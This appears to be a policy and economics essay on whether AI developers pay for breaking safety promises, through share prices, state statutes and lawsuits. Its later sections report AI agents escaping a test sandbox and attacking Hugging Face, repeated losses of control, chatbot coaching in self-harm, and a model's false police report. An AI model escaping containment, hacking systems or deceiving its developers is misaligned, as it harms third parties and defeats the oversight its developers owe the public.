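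The prospectus also lists taking public positions as a risk, because customers, governments, employees and campaigners could object to Anthropic's views on sensitive issues or to its failure to express any. This has already happened in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic says the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

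In the models of reputation, a firm loses customers only by breaking its word, but Anthropic lost the federal government as a customer by keeping to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A developer can therefore lose business whether it keeps a safety promise or breaks it, and it has a reason to break the promise if it expects to lose more from governments by keeping it than from other customers by breaking it.

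These warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic's brand depends on safety. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks before going public. But The State of AI observes that Anthropic is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus, whereas it used to gain commercially from talking about the dangers of AI because this made it look more responsible than its rivals.

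An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects a safety failure to hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases or damaged trust among business customers. Only the last is a reputational loss, so to measure it a researcher would have to subtract the effects of the other four from any fall in Anthropic's share price after an accident.

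Investors might also value Anthropic less because of its promises. It is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission, and Axios suggested in June that this could lead some investors to discount the shares. Mowshowitz explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so unhappy shareholders can sell but cannot outvote them. Investors can therefore punish or reward a broken promise mainly through the price they will pay for shares.

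### Daily prices since 19 November

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised about $81 billion, the largest listing on record. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, although the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, then rose to $126 on 4 December.

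Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would delay training its next model was the first safety news released while a frontier developer had a daily share price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.86% that day and the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%. Subtracting the index's gain leaves an abnormal return of 14.4%.

The market's reaction to the delay is not clear evidence that investors reward safety. *Anthropic Aktie* describes investors as taking the delay for a sign of strength, but it also reports that, on the same day, the index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes, which obliges some funds to buy the shares, and an analyst forecast strong revenue growth. The shares had also risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, against 2.31% for the Nasdaq Composite (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains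 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026), an abnormal return of 8.7% before the delay was known.

If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discount those profits at 15% a year, the company would lose about 1.7% of its value (15% × 6/52). Daily swings like these would hide a loss of that size. The announcement does not seem to have alarmed investors, since a large fall would have been hard to miss even on a day of good news. A researcher who knew the minute the essay appeared could exclude most other news by comparing prices just before and just after it.

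Choosing a benchmark is also difficult. On the morning of 24 November, Anthropic fell 9%, while CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that rent out computing power for AI, fell 8%, according to *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026). Measured against those two companies, Anthropic lost about one percentage point more than expected. If a lapse had become public that morning, using the whole stock market as the benchmark would have attributed to the lapse much of a fall that the whole AI sector shared.

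Buying and selling unrelated to news will distort the price for some time. Investors could trade only a small part of Anthropic's shares in the first weeks. Another 303 million become available for sale from 15 December, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. By the end of the year, index funds may buy up to 30% of the shares offered, or about 294 million, one research firm told The Korea Times. The two effects might almost cancel out over the month, but not day by day.

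Once trading in Anthropic's shares settles down, researchers can check whether the price falls when the company breaks a promise. They can also study how the price responds to other developers' lapses. A rise after a safety failure at OpenAI would mean investors expect customers to switch to Anthropic, while a fall would mean they expect the scandal to damage the whole industry, as Volkswagen's did to other German carmakers.

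The effect of a single event will still be hard to measure. Suppose Anthropic's shares eventually move a typical 3% a day more or less than the market predicts. A three-day fall would then have to exceed about 10% to be statistically significant, which is more than $160 billion even on the smaller share count. If Anthropic missed its deadline of 15 January 2027 for publishing a framework on the pace of AI development, the loss would almost certainly be much smaller. Across 25 dated lapses and safety announcements, an average effect of about 2% would be detectable. Anthropic publishes enough about its safety work that a researcher might collect 25 announcements within a few years, though probably not 25 lapses.

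## Statutes: voluntary promises turned into legal duties

Customers and investors have not visibly punished AI developers for breaking safety promises, but legislators may have done so later. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states passed laws that turn several of the promises into legal duties, and the European Union already had its own rules. On this view, a developer that published a safety report three weeks late in spring 2025 went unpunished at the time, and its penalty began in 2026, when publishing on time became compulsory. The laws count as a penalty only if the broken promises helped bring them about and if the laws leave developers worse off.

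### How self-regulation can hold off a law

Firms sometimes restrain themselves to avoid legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that people campaign for a law only if they expect to gain more from it than the campaign costs them, so a firm can prevent the campaign by voluntarily giving the public enough of what the law would provide.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. If companies' voluntary measures are already worth 7, the law would add only 3, so nobody campaigns. If people then discover that companies have cut corners and the measures are worth only 4, the law would add 6, and a campaign becomes worthwhile.

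Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* also gives conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once savings on lobbying are counted.

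The threat of a law can deter lapses that a reputational bond cannot, because voters can punish a company whose products they have never bought. But a law applies to the whole industry, so a developer that provokes one bears only part of the cost. Suppose a law would cost each of five developers $10 million, and one developer's lapse makes the law 20 percentage points more likely. The lapse has an expected cost of $2 million to that developer and $8 million to its four rivals combined. If the developer saves $5 million through the lapse, it gains while the industry as a whole loses.

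### Which promises became duties

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups the three together as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table compares the main promises with the duties that replaced them. Its Illinois column is based on National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

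| Promise | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Goes to the EU's AI Office |
| Follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | Duty to assess and reduce serious risks |
| Report on each new model | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | Goes to the AI Office |
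| Report dangerous incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay |

The European duties in the table come partly from the AI Act and partly from a code of practice that developers may sign as a way of complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign and has to show that it complies by other means.

SB 53 has been in effect the longest of the American laws. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is precise enough to compare with the earlier lapses. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

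OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier. That excuse would not work under SB 53, which defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, including the power used to train any earlier model they build on. A model can therefore need a report even if it is weaker than its maker's best. But companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the law covers a smaller model.

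Google's excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro was that the release was experimental. SB 53 requires a report by the time a developer makes a model available to others, but exempts releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have tried to use that exemption, but it would have been hard to justify for a model that anyone could use for free.

The law also requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. The six-page model card that Google published in April 2025 did not cover dangerous capabilities or mention outside testers, so it would probably not meet this requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain in general terms what they removed.

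No law in the table requires a company to devote any computing power to safety research. The nearest rule, in SB 53, forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that knowingly made a false claim to be using a fifth of its computing power for such work might break that rule. A vague pledge with no timetable, like OpenAI's in 2023, would be much harder to challenge, because the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

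California can penalise a large developer that does not follow its own framework, so a promise of restraint, such as a promise to stop training, is enforceable while it remains in the framework. The developer can remove the promise at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule allows a change to take effect almost a month before the public hears of it. Anthropic's own policy requires publication by the day the change takes effect.

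Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, the second month in which California's attorney general could have enforced it under SB 53. The company mainly cited competition and requirements it could not meet, and there is no evidence that the law was a factor. Still, SB 53 gives every developer some reason to keep its framework undemanding, because developers can be fined for breaking the commitments they make there.

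### Did the lapses cause the laws?

The best evidence that broken promises led to legal duties is a finding in SB 53. The legislature noted that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It concluded that reporting had to become mandatory. The finding names no company, but legislators probably had cases like Google's and OpenAI's in mind, because they amended the bill in the summer of 2025, a few months after critics attacked both companies over missing reports.

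SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. This closely matches the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, but the match is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have protected whistleblowers.

The history of SB 1047 is the main reason to doubt that the lapses were decisive. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, introduced it in February 2024, when most of the promises were new. That was three months before the press reported that OpenAI had left its Superalignment team short of computing power, and more than a year before the missing reports of 2025. After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others, and asked it for "workable guardrails" based on evidence about the models'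 abilities and risks.

According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the experts' final report of June 2025 strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener amended SB 53 the following month to include its findings. He said of the report that rapid progress in AI meant policymakers "must act with haste". He was worried about what the technology might soon do, and would have been even if every company had kept its word.

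A press release from Senator Wiener's office calls the developers' safety practices "industry-leading" and says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". He seems to have valued the promises mostly as a model for the law, and the praise makes it unlikely that he wanted to punish broken ones. Lawmakers can more easily require what companies have already agreed to do, because the companies will find it harder to call the requirement unworkable.

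Newsom gave different reasons for the law. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California governor's office, presents it as a way to build public trust while innovation continues. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, so California might not have legislated if Congress had.

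The lapses also cannot explain why only some states acted, since people in every state could read about them. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The three states that passed laws all had Democratic governors. The Hugging Face attack did not prompt any of these laws, because it began five days after Illinois's governor signed the last of them.

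The lapses therefore probably affected what the laws require more than whether they passed. Without the late and missing reports, California might well have passed a law that covered whistleblowers and incidents but imposed a weaker duty to publish.

### Who bore the cost

These laws apply to every large developer, whereas a penalty for a broken promise should fall on whoever broke it. They are least burdensome for companies that already did what the laws require. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, and Anthropic had good reason to support the bill because it forced rivals to match Anthropic's own disclosures. Parts of the industry also supported the Illinois law. The same duties were a burden for xAI, which had published little and done so late.

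Industry groups did expect SB 53 to be a burden. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying had weakened the bill and that California gave up safety and liability provisions. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

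The companies also gained from the delay. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. If complying with a law costs a developer $20 million a year, a two-year delay saves it $40 million. To the extent that the voluntary promises helped persuade politicians to wait, even companies that broke them profited from making them.

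### What a violation costs

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The table compares this with the penalties OpenAI could face under New York and European Union law. For the American laws, it uses OpenAI's annual revenue run rate of $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or about $95,000 a minute.

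| Law | Maximum fine | What it means for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10½ minutes of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 10½ minutes, then 32 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $390 million on 2025 revenue of $13 billion |

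If OpenAI's turnover for a full year reached $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. For a company with turnover of $400 billion, roughly that of Google's parent, it would be $12 billion.

California's fine gives a company little reason to hold back a finished model until its report is done. Suppose the model would add 5% to revenue of $50 billion a year. Each week of waiting would then cost about $48 million in revenue, 48 times the maximum fine for one violation. The statute doesn't say that each day without a report is a separate violation, but a court might count it that way, and the maximum fine for a delay as long as Google's 22 days would then be $22 million. Companies can write most of a report while they are still testing the model, and this probably does more than the fine to get reports out on time.

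A small fine can still matter if the ruling damages the company's reputation. Rulings against British financial firms did so when the firms had harmed customers or investors, but firms that had harmed third parties suffered no significant reputational loss. A ruling under SB 53 would be an official, dated finding, which most AI lapses have lacked. If investors treat a missing risk report like harm to third parties, a $1 million fine would be nearly the full cost of the violation. A ruling that a developer had lied about its safety work might cost it more, since customers and shareholders could have relied on the lie.

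Finding violations is also a problem. ARI points out that California has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these are exempt from public records requests. Illinois addresses this weakness with yearly audits, which start in 2028. Auditors will send their full reports to the state and publish redacted summaries.

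Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover the worst known safety failure of its first year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law mostly requires companies to report incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in hurt no one. The nearest category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. When California sued OpenAI over the attack, the complaint's title cited older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

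### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken that framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out the arguments.

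The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about what the framework requires. The Midas Project reads it as requiring extra safeguards for any model with High cyber risk, for example to stop the model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It found no sign that OpenAI had these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

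The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already had the best results in the world on tests of completing tasks alone. OpenAI had admitted that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

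Under SB 53, a company that wrongly claims to be following its framework has a defence if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith, so ambiguity could help OpenAI on that charge. The text contains no such defence for failing to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and whether the system card explained the old rule or changed it. If the card changed the rule, OpenAI had 30 days from the change to publish a new framework with a justification.

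OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and by early December 2026 no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known. The office may still have found something wrong but assigned its lawyers to other cases, since the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little of a company, which picks its own safety plan, may change it, and must be honest about it. He made a second allegation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. The group claims that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not published them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It is much easier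 to prove that a document is missing than that a company misread its framework, so this would be the simpler case for the state to bring.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Federal politicians have tried to remove or limit the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports that in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 would give way to such a standard because, by its own terms, it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

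A House draft in June proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. In July, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules for developers above the same 10^26 threshold. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the three state laws.

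The industry's argument is mainly about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants one standard for all 50 states, and warned in a debate on 1 December that conflicting rules burden small firms most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate covers AI laws of every kind, and hardly any of it can come from the laws that bind a handful of very large developers, which also closely resemble one another.

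None of these attempts had become a statute by the end of November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats were set to hold majorities in both houses of the next Congress. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and wanted to add audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

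The companies also made new voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for the companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It resembles the July 2023 agreement, in which companies also promised outside checks, including tests of their models by independent experts. The accord at least calls for an outside auditor, while the 2023 agreement did not settle who would audit the companies. xAI did not join the 2023 agreement.

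Maxwell and colleagues' theory offers one explanation for the timing. Three states had already passed laws, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer, and an election was five weeks away, so the companies had more reason than in 2023 to offer promises that might make a federal law seem unnecessary. Trump, who opposed binding rules, also had reason to prefer an accord. Trahan nonetheless published her plan for stronger rules seven weeks after the signing. Legislators who remember how the companies treated their 2023 promises may give less weight to new ones, in which case the earlier lapses will have weakened the developers' ability to hold off a law.

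## Court and agency records: penalties sought from particular companies

A new statute burdens careful and careless developers alike, whereas a lawsuit can make one company pay for what it did. Governments rarely sued AI developers before the summer of 2026. By mid-November, at least eight American states and a Canadian province were suing OpenAI, although no payment in any of these suits had become public.

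### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They got into its servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

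On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, because the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's value to society.

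The deception claim depends on what OpenAI had told the public. The California Attorney General objects mainly to three assurances.

| OpenAI's assurance, as the state summarises it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It monitors its models robustly | It learned of the attack from the victim |
| It tests models in sandboxes strong enough to hold them | It admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing |
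| It runs experiments under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped |

No court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's reports to the state and counts losses of control, some of which may not have been attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that it is higher than any number OpenAI had disclosed to the public.

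Neither the title nor the introduction of the complaint mentions SB 53, the Superalignment pledge or the late safety reports, and press accounts describe only the two claims above. But the case seems to involve one promise of the kind that SB 53 covers. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that the state alleges OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. If that is right, the failure might also violate SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its framework. The state could also try to treat such a breach as an "unlawful" practice under the older law.

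### What the state wants, and what it might get

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. He also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair practices, give up related profits and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The table multiplies $2,500 by the two named defendants and compares the result with OpenAI's revenue run rate of $50 billion a year. The numbers of agents and hostile actions come from the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire, and the million customers are hypothetical.

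| One violation is | Number | Penalty | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million | 37 minutes |
| A hostile action during the attack | 17,600 | $88 million | 15 hours |
| A Californian customer whom OpenAI misled | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 5 weeks |

Only the last method of counting violations would hurt OpenAI, and it fits only the deception claim, that OpenAI broke its word to customers. A judge might well reject that method or set a lower amount per violation. But the deception claim could lead to a far larger penalty than the claim that OpenAI endangered everyone else.

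Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into, would probably receive nothing from any of these penalties, which go to public funds. It is not a party to the case, and an order to return money would help people who paid OpenAI.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles the company out. He told the Associated Press that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. Bonta accuses the company of withholding information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes a passage in which he dismisses its answers to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages.

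The filing is the latest reported step in the case. On 22 November, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* quoted Bonta's newsletter, which contained nothing new about the case's progress.

### Did the state act on a broken promise or on the harm?

The timing suggests that the harm from the Hugging Face attack prompted the case. The press reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had deprived its Superalignment team of computing power, and in 2025 that it had released models without safety reports. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused it of breaking its own framework. California did not sue over any of this, although the Unfair Competition Law was available throughout. After the attack, Bonta issued a subpoena in September and sued in November.

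Harm doesn't fully explain why Bonta sued OpenAI, because NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta also found cases of their models breaking into systems. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. By mid-November he had sued only OpenAI. He may have chosen it because its agents did more damage, because its assurances were easier to challenge, or because he thought it was hiding incidents. OpenAI's complaint that he singled it out has some merit, though a state with a limited number of lawyers has to choose which company to sue first.

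The distinction between harm and a broken promise is also somewhat blurry, because one event can do harm and reveal a breach. Before July, nobody outside OpenAI could have shown that its monitoring fell short of its assurances. The attack harmed a third party and exposed the gap. In the theory's terms, the accident raised the probability that people notice a breach from close to zero to almost one.

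The promise then gave the state a legal argument. Bonta could have sued over the nuisance even if OpenAI had said nothing about its testing, but he would have had no deception claim. He would also have had little proof that the statements were false if the attack had not happened. A suit over a false or missing safety document, with no accident involved, would be much better evidence that states punish broken promises themselves.

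### Harm to ChatGPT's users

Far more states have sued OpenAI over its treatment of its own customers. Florida was first, on 1 June 2026. Florida's complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). It names Sam Altman and five OpenAI companies as defendants and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit above safety and deployed a product that encourages self-harm and violence, while falsely assuring users that it was safe.

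By November at least eight states had sued OpenAI, many of them in October. According to the Associated Press, they accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults through dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia and coaching in suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who carried out a mass school shooting.

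The theory predicts that companies suffer more for harming customers than for harming third parties, and governments' behaviour roughly fits. California sued over the Hugging Face attack, while a coalition of other states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). At least eight states went to court over ChatGPT's effects on users. But the users' cases involve children and deaths, which would prompt an attorney general to act whoever the victims were.

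In January 2026, days after opening an investigation, California Attorney General Bonta ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of sexual images of real people and of children (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Many of the victims had presumably never used Grok, xAI's chatbot. California could act quickly because the law already banned much of the material, so the state didn't need to show that xAI had promised anything.

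### Inquiries and private suits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2024 the privacy group EPIC asked it to investigate OpenAI. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) quoted the company's claim to advance "safe and beneficial" AI. No case against OpenAI is known to have followed. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack did not prompt the inquiry, and of the government actions, this one is the most likely to have arisen from something other than a single accident. The agency has named no victims and announced no penalty.

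Australia is investigating a breach of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. California alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, and that agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. The patients at risk had no say in whether OpenAI tested its agents safely, and cancelling a subscription would not have protected them.

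On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the same Californian law that Bonta used four days later. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police that the press attributed to an Anthropic model. The groups are seeking a court order but no money. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves, which is a harder test for a campaign group than for a state.

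Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a private plaintiff asked a court to make OpenAI restore its pledge of 20% of its computing power for safety. To grant this request, a judge would first have to decide what the 20% was a share of, and over what period.

| Action | Who was harmed | Publicly reported payment by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
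| California against OpenAI | Hugging Face, other website owners, allegedly misled customers | None |
| Florida and other states against OpenAI | ChatGPT users, and people they hurt | None |
| British Columbia against OpenAI | Victims of a school shooting | None |
| FTC inquiry into several developers | Not stated | None |
| Australian inquiry into the Medicare breach | Patients | None |
| Advocacy groups against five developers | Owners of the systems that agents entered, and the public | None sought |

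Lawsuits burden companies even before a court rules against them. OpenAI has to hire lawyers, answer subpoenas and take engineers off other work, and it may have to reveal documents that help the next plaintiff. These burdens aren't reputational losses, but managers would still consider them when deciding whether to keep a promise.

### The Pentagon's penalty for keeping a restriction

Anthropic was penalized sooner than OpenAI, and for the opposite conduct. After it kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in February 2026, it lost its federal business, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, a label the American government had previously associated mainly with foreign suppliers.

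When Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, the latest step in its challenge to the label was its request for the full appeals court to rehear the case. The label was therefore still in place as the company went to the stock market.

Nobody alleged that Anthropic's restriction had injured anyone. The government could act quickly because it was a customer and could stop buying without proving anything in court. To enforce a law, it would have had to find evidence, choose a statute and wait for a ruling. A developer could therefore lose a large buyer within days for keeping a safety promise, while breaking one might bring a penalty years later.

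The $200 million Pentagon contract was a small loss for a company that raised $65 billion a few months later, and the dispute also won Anthropic new customers. But Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused, and a developer with less popular principles might have lost the contract without gaining any customers.

### How the law can turn a promise into an enforceable statement

Deception law can apply to a safety promise on a company's website even though the promise is not a contract. The FTC asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. California similarly asks whether a statement is likely to deceive the public. Neither test requires proof that the company intended to deceive.

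A company that breaks a promise has not necessarily deceived anyone, because it may have meant what it said and later changed its mind. It would therefore be hard to show that the pledge OpenAI announced in July 2023 was deceptive. Jason Kwon's assurance a year later that the company was continuing to uphold the pledge would be easier to challenge, because it described what OpenAI was doing at the time. But he gave it in a letter to senators, so a state would have to argue that it also reached customers.

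Investigators, unlike customers, can demand documents. A state could subpoena OpenAI's records of how it allocated its computing power. In principle, that makes promises to commit resources much easier to enforce than the theory of reputation suggests.

A deception claim requires a material statement, meaning one that is likely to affect customers' choices. The claim can therefore fail for nearly the same reason as Klein and Leffler's bond, which fails when customers were never paying for the promise. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a developer could try to rebut that presumption with surveys showing that customers choose models for their coding ability.

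Securities law protects investors. Under the main American rule against securities fraud, investors can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly made a false statement if the statement inflated the price they paid for shares and the price fell when the truth came out. If the false statement was in the documents for a share offering, they usually don't have to prove intent. Investors in a publicly traded company generally don't have to show that they read the statement, because they can rely on the market price. Buyers of OpenAI's privately sold shares can sue too, but each would have to show that the statement influenced them.

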